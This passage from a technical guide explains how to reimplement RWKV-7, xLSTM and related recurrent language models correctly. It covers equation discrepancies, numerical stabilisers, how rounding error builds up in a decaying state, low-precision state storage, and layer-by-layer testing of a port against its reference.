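The matrix also determines what happens to an error in the state. Peng and colleagues prove that its eigenvalues all lie between −1 and 1. An error can still grow in a single step, because the matrix is not symmetric when the entries of a differ. Peng and colleagues also prove that if a is the same at every token, the total amplification is at most 1/√(smallest entry of a), which is 10 for an entry of 0.01. They don't prove a limit for the real model, where a changes from token to token, but they report no problems in practice.

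### An RWKV-7 decode step

For one new token, each layer does the following:

1. Apply layer normalisation to the input x, then mix it with the previous token's normalised input in six different proportions: x + μ ⊙ (x_prev − x), with a learned μ for each. This is the token shift.
2. Multiply three of the mixtures by full matrices to get the receptance r (the query), a key k and a value v.
3. Compute four gates with low-rank pairs of matrices: the decay w, the removal rate a, a value gate ν and an output gate g.
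4. Multiply k by a learned vector ξ and scale each head's part to length 1 to get κ̂. Separately, compute k̃ = k ⊙ (1 + α ⊙ (a − 1)), with a learned α.
5. In every layer after the first, mix v with the first layer's value for the same token.
6. Update S and compute Sr.
7. Apply group normalisation, add a bonus for the current token, multiply by g and by the output matrix, and add the layer's original input.
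8. Pass the result through the channel-mixing block, which has its own layer normalisation and token shift. It expands the vector to four times its width, sets negative entries to zero, squares the rest, and projects back to the original width. Add the block's input.

The first layer also has an extra layer normalisation before step 1.

A layer therefore carries the matrix S and two token-shift buffers from token to token. *candle-mi 0.1.5*, a Rust rewrite for interpretability documented on Docs.rs, keeps the same three tensors and starts them all at zero. Across all layers of the 2.9-billion-parameter model, the matrices hold 5,242,880 numbers and the buffers hold 163,840. The two buffers have the same shape, but one holds the input to step 1 and the other holds the input to step 8, both after layer normalisation. Saving the mixed vector instead of the normalised input would leave the first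 token's output unchanged but make the second token's output wrong.

In step 4, the program has to normalise each head separately. The smallest released model has a width of 768 and 12 heads. Normalising the whole vector at once would leave each head's key with a squared length of about 1/12, so the layer would remove only about a twelfth of what it should. Leaving out the normalisation can make the layer remove too much. In the example above, a removal key of 2p would subtract 20p from a state that holds only 5p.

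### The gates and the decay

The four gates have similar weights, but their nonlinear functions sit in different places:

| Gate | Between the two matrices | After them | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decay w | tanh | exp(−0.607 × sigmoid) | yes |
| Removal rate a | nothing | sigmoid | yes |
| Value gate ν | nothing | sigmoid | yes |
| Output gate g | sigmoid | nothing | no |

The output gate can therefore be negative or larger than 1. A port that moved the gate's sigmoid to the end would load the same weights and run without an error.

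The constant 0.607 is e^(−0.5), and the decay is

w = exp(−e^(−0.5) · sigmoid(d)),

where d is the output of the low-rank pair. Peng and colleagues say that this rearranges an older formula, exp(−exp(−0.5 − softplus(d))). The two agree only if the older formula has softplus(−d), because exp(−softplus(−d)) = sigmoid(d). For d = 2 the first formula gives a decay of 0.586, and the older one as printed gives 0.930. After ten tokens, the correct layer would keep 0.5% of a contribution and the mistaken one 48%. Both decays are inside the allowed range, so a range check would not reveal the error.

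The paper's plain PyTorch kernel is easy to misuse in two more ways. It computes the decay as exp(−exp(w)) from its argument w, so w must be the inner quantity −0.5 − softplus(−d), not the finished decay. If the caller passes a decay of 0.9, the kernel uses 0.085. The kernel's argument a is −κ̂, not the removal rate a, which enters through the argument b = a ⊙ κ̂.

### Where the RWKV-7 equations and pseudocode disagree

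The printed equation for step 5 is v = v₀ + ν(v_own − v₀), where v₀ is the first layer's value and v_own is the current layer's own value. The pseudocode instead uses v = v_own + ν(v₀ − v_own). With v₀ = 2, v_own = 10 and ν = 0.25, the equation gives 4 and the pseudocode gives 8. A model could learn equally well under either convention, but weights trained under one don't work under the other. The pseudocode is probably right, since independent notes by zndx interpolate in the same direction.

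The first layer's value belongs to the current token, so it is not part of the state. A researcher who runs a later layer on its own still has to supply it. Changing this value also changes the values in all later layers directly, in addition to its effect through the ordinary path from layer to layer.

For the bonus, the equation is more likely to be correct than the pseudocode. The equation adds (r · (ρ ⊙ k̃))v, where ρ is a learned vector and k̃ is the modified key, and an appendix repeats the formula with k̃. The pseudocode uses the unmodified key k instead. If k = 1, a = 0.2 and α = 1, then k̃ is 0.2, and the pseudocode's bonus is five times as large as the equation's. Working programs often overwrite k with the modified key, which would explain why the pseudocode has k.

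RWKV-7 adds the bonus after the group normalisation, so nothing rescales it. Doubling r would leave the normalised part of the output almost unchanged but double the bonus. Queries or keys therefore can't be rescaled freely in RWKV-7 as they can in RetNet.

In the project's RWKV-6 step code on GitHub, *RWKV v6 demo cuda bf16*, the program reads the old state plus a weighted product for the current token, then updates the state. RWKV-7 updates the state first, then reads the new state and adds the bonus outside it. A port adapted from RWKV-6 code would need to change that order.

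The RWKV-6 code also casts doubt on the ε that the RWKV-7 pseudocode gives for group normalisation. RWKV-6 multiplies 0.00001 by the head size, 64, which according to a code comment is equivalent to dividing the input by 8 and using the ordinary 0.00001. The RWKV-7 pseudocode instead multiplies 0.00001 by H, which there is the number of heads. The two rules agree only at a model width of 4,096, where there are also 64 heads. For the smallest model, the RWKV-6 rule gives 0.00064 and the pseudocode gives 0.00012. If a head's outputs had a standard deviation of 0.1, the normalised values would differ by about 2.5%. RWKV-7 probably kept the head size, but a port should take the value from the released code.

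### Prompts and reference programs for RWKV-7

As with RetNet, a port also has to put the right special token at the start of the prompt. Peng and colleagues tested this on 142 passages from LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. In each passage, the last word was also the first word and appeared nowhere in between. Without an end-of-text token at the start, the smallest model answered 9.2% correctly, with a perplexity of 357. With the token, it answered 36.6% correctly, with a perplexity of 16.4.

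RWKV-7 also has more than one candidate for the reference implementation. The project's readme, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, lists separate demo programs for the parallel and step-by-step modes. A hybrid model's code on Hugging Face imports chunked, fused and plain recurrent versions of the RWKV-7 layer, but uses the plain one for all three if the GPU kernel imports fail, so the same script can do different arithmetic on two machines. Another copy of the readme on Ecosyste.ms warns that the RWKV-7 layer in Flash Linear Attention, a kernel library, is "NOT aligned" with the reference. It cites initialisation and training settings, so the warning doesn't show that the library computes wrong outputs from trained weights.

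Peng and colleagues found the state-update kernel sensitive to numerical precision and used a float32 version to train their largest family of models. But a copy of the inference code on Hugging Face, titled *The RWKV Language Model*, turns on TF32, a less precise format, for matrix multiplications.

### The two cells of xLSTM

xLSTM is a family of models built from two kinds of cell, which Beck, Pöppel and colleagues (2024), in *xLSTM*, call sLSTM and mLSTM.

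An sLSTM cell stores single numbers. Its gates take the cell outputs for the previous token as input, so those outputs are part of the state. The program can't compute the gates for token 100 until it has finished token 99, so the cell has no parallel form, and even prefill must go one token at a time.

An mLSTM cell stores a matrix and computes its gates from the current input alone, which makes parallel and chunkwise forms possible. The name xLSTM[7:1] means seven mLSTM blocks for each sLSTM block, so a 48-block model has 42 mLSTM blocks and 6 sLSTM blocks.

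The released 7-billion-parameter model uses only mLSTM cells. *xLSTM 7B* (Beck, Pöppel and colleagues, 2025) describes 32 blocks of eight heads, with keys of 256 entries and values of 512. The matrices hold about 33.6 million numbers, or 134 megabytes in float32. The 7B model drops the short convolution of the 2024 mLSTM block, so it needs no convolution buffer. It also computes the gates from the block's input instead of from the queries, keys and values. Because of these differences, a port of the 2024 block can't simply load the 7B weights.

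### The mLSTM update and its running maximum

With S for the matrix memory, which the xLSTM papers call C, the mLSTM update is

Sₜ = fₜSₜ₋₁ + iₜvₜkₜᵀ

nₜ = fₜnₜ₋₁ + iₜkₜ

yₜ = Sₜqₜ / max(|nₜ·qₜ|, 1).

The forget gate f is a single number per head, the sigmoid of a projection of the input. The input gate is i = exp(ĩ), where ĩ is another such projection. The normaliser n sums the keys with the same weights as S, so Sq/(n·q) is a weighted average of the stored values if every key has a positive dot product with the query. The lower bound of 1 on the denominator prevents division by a number close to zero.

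The exponential is what causes trouble. Float32 overflows just above e^88, so a log input gate of 100 would break the calculation, even though the output is only a ratio. The solution is to track a running maximum,

mₜ = max(log fₜ + mₜ₋₁, ĩₜ),

and to replace the gates by

fₜ′ = exp(log fₜ + mₜ₋₁ − mₜ) and iₜ′ = exp(ĩₜ − mₜ).

Neither new gate can exceed 1, and at least one equals 1. If the stored state before the step is e^(−mₜ₋₁) times the true state, then after the step it is e^(−mₜ) times the true state, because both new gates contain the factor e^(−mₜ). The same holds for n.

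Take two tokens with a forget gate of 1, log input gates of 0 and 3, and keys and values of 1.

- True state: the first token gives e⁰ = 1, and the second gives 1 + e³ = 21.09.
- Stored state: m is 0 after the first token, and the stored state is 1. The second token raises m to 3, so f′ = e⁻³ = 0.05 and i′ = 1, and the stored state becomes 0.05 + 1 = 1.05.

The ratio of 21.09 to 1.05 is e³, about 20.09. The normaliser has the same two values, so a query of 1 gives an output of 1 in both cases.

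The lower bound has to shrink with everything else, from 1 to e^(−m). The 2024 paper's main text prints the bound as 1 and refers to the stabiliser separately, so a reader who combines the two could leave the bound at 1. With a query of 1, the mistake doesn't show, because the stored n·q is 1.05, which is above 1. With a query of 0.5, the correct output is still 1, but the mistaken program outputs 0.52. With a query of 0.02, the true n·q is 0.42, which is below 1, so the bound applies. The rescaled bound then gives the correct output, 0.021/0.0498 = 0.42, while a bound of 1 gives 0.021.

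The 7B model then normalises each head's output before applying the output gate, which hides much of the error. The denominator is one number per head, so an error in it cancels, just as RetNet's score normalisation does, as long as ε is negligible. The error doesn't cancel when the input gates are very small. Suppose a head has seen one token with ĩ = −10, and m is also −10. The true state is 0.000045 and the stored state is 1. The correct bound, e¹⁰ (about 22,026), brings the output back to 0.000045, which becomes 0.014 after RMS normalisation with ε = 0.00001. With the bound left at 1, the normalised output would be about 1. Such gates are realistic at least early in training, since *xLSTM 7B* recommends initialising the input-gate bias to a large negative value such as −10.

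### One output, several possible states

The output does not depend on the choice of m, because multiplying S, n and the lower bound by the same positive factor leaves their ratio unchanged. Two correct programs can therefore store different states.

For example, a chunkwise program could use one maximum for a whole chunk, which in the two-token example would be 3 from the start. The first token's state would then be e⁻³ = 0.05 instead of the recurrent program's 1. Its normaliser and lower bound would also be 0.05, so both programs would output 1 for a query of 1. Adding 0.05 to each stored state would increase the recurrent program's state by 5% and double the chunkwise program's.

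The scale of the stored state also depends on the starting value of m, which the printed update doesn't specify. With a first log input gate of −10 and a forget gate near 1, if m starts at 0, it stays near 0 and the stored state is 0.000045. If m starts at minus infinity, the stored state is 1.

At the end of a chunk, though, recurrent and chunkwise programs store the same state up to rounding if they start from the same m and both include the forget gates in the maximum. Beck, Pöppel and colleagues (2025), in *Tiled Flash Linear Attention*, describe kernels that compute a state only once per chunk, so the states in between are not available for comparison anyway. (Their formula for dividing the gates into chunks uses the number of chunks where it needs the chunk length. A literal port would be right only when the two are equal.)

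To compare two stored states, a researcher can multiply one by the exponential of the difference between their m values. States from different programs may also differ by a fixed factor. The 2024 paper scales the keys by 1/√d, while the 7B paper scales the queries, so for keys of 256 entries the 7B paper's stored matrix is 16 times larger, ignoring bias terms. This is a published instance of the doubled-state example from the first section. One paper's matrix is also written as the transpose of the other's.

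A program that passes S and n from prefill to decoding must also pass m. Suppose a third token arrives in the example, with a log input gate of 0 and a forget gate of 1. That token should make up 1/22.09, or 4.5%, of the total weight. If the decode step resets m to 0, it treats the stored 1.05 as the true state, and the new token gets 1/2.05, or 49%. The output normalisation can't correct this, because the error changes the balance between old and new values. Patching a state from one prompt into another also requires moving S, n and m together.

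### The caps in the 7B model

The 7B model applies a soft cap, 15 · tanh(x/15), to the input and forget gate projections before the exponential and the sigmoid. The cap barely changes small values (1 becomes 0.9985), but it reduces 10 to 8.74, so leaving it out would make that input gate 3.5 times too large. A test could miss this error if the projections stay near zero.

The cap also makes the running maximum less necessary. An input gate can't exceed e¹⁵, about 3.3 million, and a forget gate can't exceed sigmoid(15), about 0.9999997. Even if both stayed at their limits forever, the total weight in the state would approach about 10¹³, far below the float32 limit of about 3 × 10³⁸. Unless the keys or values were enormous, a float32 rewrite for interpretability could therefore drop the running maximum, m, and store the true state, which would have the same scale at every token. It would match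 the reference within a tolerance but not bit for bit. This would not be safe in float16, whose largest value is 65,504.

The final logits have a separate cap, 30 · tanh(z/30). Leaving it out changes the probabilities but not which logit is highest, except in near-ties, which the cap's rounding may turn into exact ties. With the cap, logits of 20 and 18 become 17.48 and 16.11, so the first token is about 3.9 times as probable as the second instead of 7.4 times.

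## Numerical experiments: how rounding differences arise and spread

A port that implements every equation correctly will still round some numbers differently from its reference. In a recurrent layer, these small differences enter the state, which carries them to later tokens. How much they accumulate depends mainly on how fast the state decays.

### How error builds up in a decaying state

Take a single entry of the state and a constant decay a. The reference computes Sₜ = aSₜ₋₁ + uₜ, where uₜ is the current token's product of a value and a key. The port does the same but makes a new error δₜ at each token, whose size is at most e. This error includes rounding in the update and any difference in the values and keys that arrive from the layers below. Subtracting one equation from the other gives the total error E:

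Eₜ = aEₜ₋₁ + δₜ

If both programs start from the same state, then

|Eₜ| ≤ e(1 + a + a² + … + aᵗ⁻¹) = e(1 − aᵗ)/(1 − a) < e/(1 − a).

With RetNet's default decays, the fastest-forgetting of eight heads has a = 1 − 1/32 = 0.96875, so its error stays below 32e. The slowest has a = 1 − 2⁻¹², and its limit is 4,096e. The slow head takes thousands of tokens to get near that limit:

| Tokens processed | Largest possible error, fastest head | Largest possible error, slowest head |
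|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31e | 99e |
| 1,000 | 32e | 887e |
| 10,000 | 32e | 3,740e |

A 100-token test would therefore reach only 2.4% of the slow head's limit.

These figures assume that every error has the same sign. If the errors are independent and average to zero, with standard deviation s, the total has a standard deviation of at most s/√(1 − a²), which is about 4s for the fastest head and 45s for the slowest. But rounding to the nearest number can introduce a systematic bias, as *ReplaySSM* notes. For example, the slowest RetNet head should shrink each entry by 1/4,096 of its value per token. If a program stored the state in bfloat16, where the next number below 1 is 0.99609, an entry of 1 would shrink to 0.99976 and round back to 1 at every token until new input changed it.

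Stochastic rounding avoids the bias by choosing between the two neighbouring numbers at random, with the nearer one more likely. Here it would round down one time in 16. The result is right on average but has some random error.

### When the decay depends on the input

In Mamba-2 and GLA the decay changes from token to token, so Eₜ = aₜEₜ₋₁ + δₜ. If no decay exceeds some ceiling below 1, the same derivation works with the ceiling in place of a (in GLA, each key channel has its own ceiling). But the equations of Mamba-2 don't set a useful ceiling. Over a run of tokens with decays close to 1, the error can grow by nearly e per token. A single token with a decay close to 0 then erases almost all of the accumulated error, along with the state. Two prompts of the same length can therefore end with very different errors. In the xLSTM 7B model, the cap on the forget gate sets a ceiling, but this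 only limits the error to about 3.3 million e, which is too loose to be useful.

Two programs can also compute different decays. If the port uses âₜ instead of aₜ, the error at that token includes (âₜ − aₜ)Sₜ₋₁, which grows with the size of the state. When a head with a = 1 − 2⁻¹² receives the same input u at every token, its state approaches 4,096u. With a decay 0.0001 too large, the port's state approaches about 6,940u. The decay therefore needs more precision than most other numbers in the layer, which is why computing it in bfloat16 caused comparatively large errors in Santoni and Thapar's Mamba-2 test.

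RWKV-7 replaces the decay with a matrix, so old errors pass through

Eₜ = Eₜ₋₁Gₜ + δₜ, where Gₜ = Diag(wₜ) − κ̂ₜ(aₜ ⊙ κ̂ₜ)ᵀ.

The removal step subtracts whatever the state returns for the removal key, including any error, so full removal clears the error stored under that key. The step can also spread errors between channels. For example, with removal key (0.6, 0.8), removal rates (1, 0) and no decay, an error of (0, 1) becomes (−0.48, 1), which is 11% longer. Repeating the step many times brings the error to (−1.33, 1), which is 67% longer than the original.

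No simple formula replaces e/(1 − a) here, because Peng and colleagues' limit on the amplification doesn't cover removal rates that change from token to token. The error that a trained RWKV-7 model accumulates therefore has to be measured.

### Chunkwise and recurrent decoding of the same layer

*KVBuffer* (Zou and Zhong, 2026) measures how much the output changes when a program decodes chunkwise instead of recurrently. Like *ReplaySSM*, its method buffers recent keys and values and updates the state only when the buffer is full. The numerical tests used Qwen3-Next, which is not one of the five architectures. It combines ordinary attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers, which have one decay per head, like Mamba-2, and remove old values with the delta rule that RWKV-7 extends.

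Both versions started from the same state and received the same random inputs for up to 1,024 decode steps, with a buffer of 16 tokens. The mean differences were:

| Tokens decoded | Outputs, absolute | Outputs, relative | State, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.00006% | |
| 4 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.05% | |
| 16 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.08% | 9.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 128 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.09% | 9.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
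| 1,024 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.05% | 9.2 × 10⁻⁷ |

The relative difference is the size of a float32 rounding error at the first token and almost a thousand times larger by the fourth. The buffer is probably the cause, because Zou and Zhong by default store the state in float32 but the buffered keys and values in bfloat16, and the buffered tokens matter more after the first step. *ReplaySSM* stores one of its buffered quantities for Gated DeltaNet in float16, which is more precise than bfloat16.

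After the fourth token the difference stops growing. Zou and Zhong also tested a parallel version that keeps every past key and value and has no state. It differed from the recurrent version by 4.4 to 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ at every length from 4 tokens upwards, with no trend.

The error bound predicts a flat curve for a layer that forgets quickly, but the error in a layer that forgets slowly should grow. In the slowest RetNet head, even independent random errors would have grown about sevenfold between tokens 16 and 1,024. The test used random Gaussian inputs, which don't necessarily produce the decays close to 1 that a trained head may use on real text. The test is therefore good evidence that the chunkwise program is correct, but weaker evidence about how errors accumulate over long sequences in trained models.

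The effect on task accuracy was small. On 1,000 questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, recurrent decoding answered 94.5% correctly, and chunkwise decoding with five different buffer sizes scored between 94.1% and 94.9%. The sampling error with 1,000 questions is about 0.7 percentage points. The answers were also short, usually tens of tokens, so small errors had few chances to change a token.

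Zou and Zhong's last check used speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the main model verifies them together. The main model accepted an average of 2.99 tokens with both the parallel and the recurrent method. This is also an average, but it depends more directly on the main model's choice of tokens than task accuracy does. Similarly, the June 2026 blog post on *ReplaySSM* reports that the same number of drafted tokens were accepted per step with its method as with the standard one, on GSM8K prompts without random sampling.

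It is unclear which version should count as correct. Developers usually train these models with chunkwise code, but serving software usually decodes recurrently. Zou and Zhong argue that this mismatch can reduce accuracy in long generations and destabilise reinforcement learning, although their experiments don't test this. If they are right, a port that exactly matches the recurrent decoder may be further from the model's training arithmetic than one that doesn't.

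### Keeping a low-precision copy out of later updates

Much coarser rounding makes the accumulation easier to see. Storing the state in fewer bits speeds up decoding because the GPU moves less data. But in ordinary decoding, the program reads the rounded state, updates it, and rounds it again at every token. Each rounding error enters the next update, which is the situation the error bound describes.

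The October 2026 version of *ReplaySSM* offers a way out. It keeps two copies of its checkpoint (the old state to which it adds the buffered inputs), one at high and one at low precision:

1. On most steps, the program reads the low-precision copy, adds the effect of the buffered inputs, and computes the output. It stores only the new input.
2. When the buffer is full, after 16 tokens in these experiments, the program reads the high-precision copy instead and applies all the buffered inputs to it.
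3. It saves the result as the new high-precision checkpoint, makes a new low-precision copy from it, and empties the buffer.

The program discards the low-precision copy after one window and never uses it to update the state, so the error in that copy affects only that window's outputs.

Let e be the error from one low-precision rounding. In the slowest RetNet head, rounding at every token can produce a total error of up to 4,096e. Keeping a single low-precision checkpoint and rounding it once every 16 tokens reduces this limit to e/(1 − a¹⁶), or about 256e, where a is the head's decay factor per token. If a high-precision copy is kept as well, the checkpoint's low-precision error is at most e, however long the text, plus whatever error the high-precision copy accumulates.

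The experiments used four hybrid models, two with Mamba-2 layers (Nemotron-3) and two with Gated DeltaNet layers (Qwen3.5). The researchers gave each version the same text from a collection of books and measured how far its outputs diverged from those of ordinary decoding with a float32 state. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and a single checkpoint in a 4-bit format, the KL divergence grew with length and reached 0.136 after 128,000 tokens. Keeping the recurrence in float32 and using the 4-bit copy only for reading cut it by a factor of about 36, to 0.0038, and the remaining error didn't grow with length. For tokens drawn from the reference's distribution, the 4-bit version's probabilities were about 13% lower than the reference's on (geometric) average with one checkpoint, and 0.4% lower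 with two (float32 and 4-bit). A float16 recurrence with stochastic rounding did almost as well as float32.

The effect on answers was also largest in long texts. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, using a single 4-bit checkpoint lowered the four models' scores by an average of 13 percentage points. Using the 4-bit copy only for reading, with a float16 recurrence, reduced the drop to 2.4 points. The larger Nemotron-3 model's score fell by between 0 and 2 points on the half of the questions with the shorter answers, but by 28 points on the quarter with the longest answers, whose median length was 61,000 tokens. With separate copies (4-bit for reading, 8-bit for the recurrence), the drop on that quarter was 3.4 points.

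These numbers show that error can build up in real Mamba-2 hybrids over tens of thousands of tokens. They don't predict how large the errors in a port for interpretability will be, because such a port would never store the state in 4 bits. They also show that little of the error shows up in task accuracy. With a single 8-bit checkpoint, KL divergence clearly grew on Qwen3.5, yet the four models' average accuracy stayed within the noise of the float32 results on all three benchmarks.

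Gated DeltaNet needs one more precaution. Its buffer stores a correction, the new value minus the value the state already returns for that key. On most steps, the program calculates this correction from the low-precision copy. Suppose the high-precision state returns 5 for a key, the low-precision copy returns 5.2, and the new value is 9. With full replacement and no decay, the correction is 3.8. Adding it to the high-precision state gives 8.8 instead of 9, and the error carries over to later tokens. *ReplaySSM* warns that such errors can grow without limit as the decay approaches 1. It therefore stores the original value as well and recalculates the correction from the high-precision state before each update. RWKV-7 also subtracts a value it reads from the state, so it would presumably need the same precaution.

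Having two copies also matters for experiments that change the state. An edit to the low-precision copy alone would affect the output for at most the rest of the window, while an edit to the high-precision copy alone would have no effect until the next update.

### Which operations tolerate low precision

Tumma, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *LinQuant*, looked at prefill instead of decoding. They ran most of a chunkwise recurrence on 8-bit integers, but not all of it:

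- The matrix products that write a chunk into the state, read the state, and compare queries with keys use 8-bit inputs. The sum over values within a chunk uses 8-bit values but float16 arithmetic.
- The state that passes from one chunk to the next stays in float32. As in ReplaySSM, the program makes a low-precision copy for reading.
- In delta-rule layers, each correction depends on the earlier ones in the same chunk. The program solves for all of them together in float32.

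They then measured perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, for hybrid models in which only the recurrence used 8-bit numbers:

| Model | Recurrent layer | Original precision | Plain 8-bit | 8-bit with LinQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H Base | Mamba-2 | 6.035 | 6.162 | 6.054 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Gated DeltaNet | 8.056 | 8.114 | 8.066 |
| Kimi Linear 48B | Kimi Delta Attention | 5.519 | 5.551 | 5.530 |

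LinQuant improves on plain 8-bit through changes that would have no effect in exact arithmetic. One multiplies each channel of the query by a constant and divides the same channel of the key by it, as in the earlier example of the doubled state. An 8-bit format has only 256 levels, so if channels share a scale and one is much larger than the rest, the small channels use only a few of them. Rescaling spreads the levels more evenly. Another change rotates the queries and keys together. Mamba-2 can carry the rotated state from chunk to chunk because one decay applies to the whole head. GLA can't, because its decays differ between channels, but it can use the rescaling.

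These changes also alter the stored state. A rotation could spread a feature that a researcher found in one channel of the original state across all the channels, even though the model's output stays almost the same.

To compare types of layer, Tumma and colleagues trained small models that shared everything except the recurrence, and used a harsher 6-bit format to make the differences clearer. These are the results for models with 340 million parameters that normalise their queries and keys:

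| Layer | How it forgets | Original perplexity | Plain 6-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | It doesn't | 17.12 | 25.71 |
| Mamba-2 | One decay per head | 15.55 | 16.03 |
| GLA | One decay per channel | 15.10 | 15.65 |
| DeltaNet | Removes old values | 15.68 | 15.93 |

Rounding affects the layer without decay by far the most, as the error bound would suggest. DeltaNet also has no decay but does well, perhaps because it removes old errors along with old values, though the experiment doesn't isolate this cause. A state that never shrinks can also reach a wider range of values, which makes its 8-bit copy coarser.

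Normalising the queries and keys also matters a great deal. Removing this step brings GLA closer to the published design but raised its perplexity from 16.07 to 20.28. The same change raised the perplexity of a version of Mamba-2 with a write gate, which acts as the step size, from 16.19 to 17.67.

Tumma and colleagues also tested published models that use only Mamba-2 layers. With 4-bit weights, the 2.7-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 9.286 with 16-bit activations and 9.441 under SSDi8, an existing method that runs the recurrence on 8-bit numbers and keeps even the state in 8 bits. LinQuant's changes lowered the SSDi8 figure to 9.383. These perplexities come from the prefill code, so they don't cover greedy decoding.

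None of the experiments by Zou and Zhong, the ReplaySSM researchers, or Tumma and colleagues includes RetNet, RWKV-7 or xLSTM. The derivations above indicate where error should build up in those three models, but measurements are needed to confirm it.

### Run-to-run variation and fixed differences

Apart from those caused by stochastic rounding, the differences described so far are between two programs that each give the same result every time they run with the same input under the same conditions. Run-to-run variation is a separate problem, in which a single program gives different results for the same prompt.

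The 2025 work on transformers explains most of this variation. The order of addition can change with the batch size (the number of requests a server processes together), which depends on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines rewrote three operations (RMS normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention) so that the order of addition for one request doesn't depend on the others in the batch. With these batch-invariant kernels, 1,000 runs of the prompt about Richard Feynman produced one distinct answer instead of 80. The kernels were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to generate 1,000 sequences in one test.

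In Yuan and colleagues' bfloat16 runs, changing the batch size and the choice of GPUs changed the reasoning model's accuracy by up to 9% and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens. Their remedy, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits to save memory but computes in float32. LayerCast makes rounding errors much smaller, so they seldom change a token, while batch-invariant kernels make the errors repeatable. Repeatability alone doesn't help a port match its reference, because two programs can each be repeatable and still give different results.

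For recurrent models, the state update treats each sequence separately, so its result need not depend on the batch. But the matrix multiplications before and after it are the same kind as in a transformer and can vary with the batch in the same way. Buffered decoding can also change the order of addition. When *ReplaySSM* runs with speculative decoding, the buffer fills faster if the main model accepts more drafted tokens, so a different drafting model could change when the program updates its checkpoint, even if the text is the same. Hardware can have a similar effect. Zou and Zhong choose the buffer size by timing several options, and the fastest was 22 tokens for one Qwen3.5 model on one type of GPU but 8 for a larger Qwen3.5 model on another type.

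The simplest way to separate the two kinds of difference is to compare runs of the reference with each other, using the batch sizes and GPUs planned for the comparison with the port. If two runs of the reference differ on 3 of 100 prompts, 3 differences between the port and the reference are no evidence of a mistake in the port. Averaging over many runs reduces the effect of run-to-run variation but does not change a fixed difference.

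The distinction also affects experiments within a single program. Suppose a researcher runs a model without changes on a batch of 64 prompts, then patches an activation and runs one of those prompts alone. Any change in the output combines the effects of the patch and the batch size. Running both versions in batches of the same size, with the prompt in the same position, removes most of this problem. A fixed difference from the reference would remain in both runs, but much of it should cancel when the researcher subtracts one result from the other.

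## Tests of a reimplementation against its reference

A correct port differs slightly from its reference because of rounding, but an incorrect one may also differ only slightly if the prompt is easy. A good test distinguishes the two and locates the mistake. Testing single layers first helps, because mistakes are easiest to find there, and greedy decoding is best left until the end.

### What to fix before the first run

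A name such as "Mamba-2" or "RWKV-7" doesn't identify one program. Before comparing anything, a tester has to write down:

- the checkpoint (the file of trained weights), its revision and its configuration;
- the version of the reference code and of the libraries it uses;
- the tokenizer, and any special token that goes in front of the prompt;
- the precision of the weights, the state, the other internal values and the matrix multiplications;
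- the hardware, the batch size and the chunk size.

Two people who follow the instructions on the RWKV project's wiki a month apart may run different programs, because the instructions install the newest development copy of the kernel library Flash Linear Attention and load a 0.4-billion-parameter RWKV-7 model with an option that also runs model code from Hugging Face. The page for *rwkv-fla*, a variant of the same library, includes a warning about possible problems with the fused chunkwise kernels outside version 2.2 of Triton, the language the kernels are written in, and a test to run.

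New kernels can also change the rounding without changing the equations. A post by NVIDIA (2026) describes three optimised Mamba-2 kernels. According to the post's AI-generated summary, one kernel converts numbers to TF32, and a tuning program searches for the best block size for each input shape. The order of addition could therefore depend on the prompt's length.

The documentation for Modular's *mamba2_ssd_scan*, a port of one Mamba-2 operation to the programming language Mojo, specifies its target well. It names the official function the port must match and gives the precision as bfloat16 for inputs and outputs and float32 for sums and states.

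The test also needs weights. Mamba-2 has official checkpoints in five sizes, but RetNet had none when syncdoth published *RetNet*, a port for the Hugging Face library. According to its readme, the untrained model should generate gibberish. A tester could still copy the same random weights into a port and into TorchScale, the official RetNet code, and compare the outputs. With a community checkpoint, the configuration matters as much as the weights. For example, *modeling_retnet* contains both published decay formulas, and a setting determines which one is used.

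### Comparing layer by layer

The next step is to run the reference once and save the token IDs, the input and output of every layer, each layer's final state, and the logits for the whole vocabulary. For 512 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, float32 logits take up about 100 megabytes.

The tester then gives each layer of the port the saved input of the same layer in the reference, so only the faulty layers fail. If layer 7 received the port's own layer-6 output instead, a mistake in layer 3 would disturb layer 7 as well. The tester can locate a fault within a layer the same way, by comparing values after the projection, the convolution, the state update and the normalisation. Once every layer passes, the tester runs the whole port from the token IDs to see how the remaining differences add up.

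It can be hard to tell whether a small difference between the two programs' outputs comes from rounding or from a wrong formula. Running both in float64, which stores 52 mantissa bits instead of float32's 23, shrinks rounding errors by a factor of several hundred million but doesn't shrink the error from a wrong formula. Fused kernels often don't accept float64, so this test usually requires a version of the reference without them.

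A float32 tolerance can be based on how much the reference's own outputs vary, for instance when it processes the same text with two chunk sizes. A port whose outputs differ from the reference's by about that much is probably correct, but a difference a hundred times larger needs an explanation, even if it passes a looser tolerance.

### Comparing a full pass with prefill and single steps

The preceding tests can all pass without running the decode step. One way to test that step is to run the port on a whole 600-token text at once, then start again, prefill only the first m tokens, and process the rest one at a time. The logits should agree at every position for any m.

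Some values of m are much more likely to reveal a mistake than others. With chunks of 256 tokens and a convolution over four, useful values are

- 1, 2, 3 and 4, where the convolution buffer is still filling up or has just become full;
- 255, 256 and 257, around the first chunk boundary;
- 511, 512 and 513, around the second.

At m = 256 the prompt fills its chunk exactly and needs no padding, so the test can't catch a padding mistake. At 255 the port has to pad one position, and at 257 it has to pad 255. The test should also compare the states, because an error in a slowly decaying head may barely affect the first few logits.

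Programs sometimes process several new tokens in one call after the prefill, for example in speculative decoding or when they split a long prompt into pieces. This case needs a separate test, which should check that the logits for the first new token are the same, up to rounding, whether the call contains only that token or 15 others after it.

RetNet's token positions also need checking. In *modeling_retnet*, the recurrent mode calculates the rotation angle from the sequence length it receives, so a caller that passed a length of 1 at each step would assign position 0 to every token.

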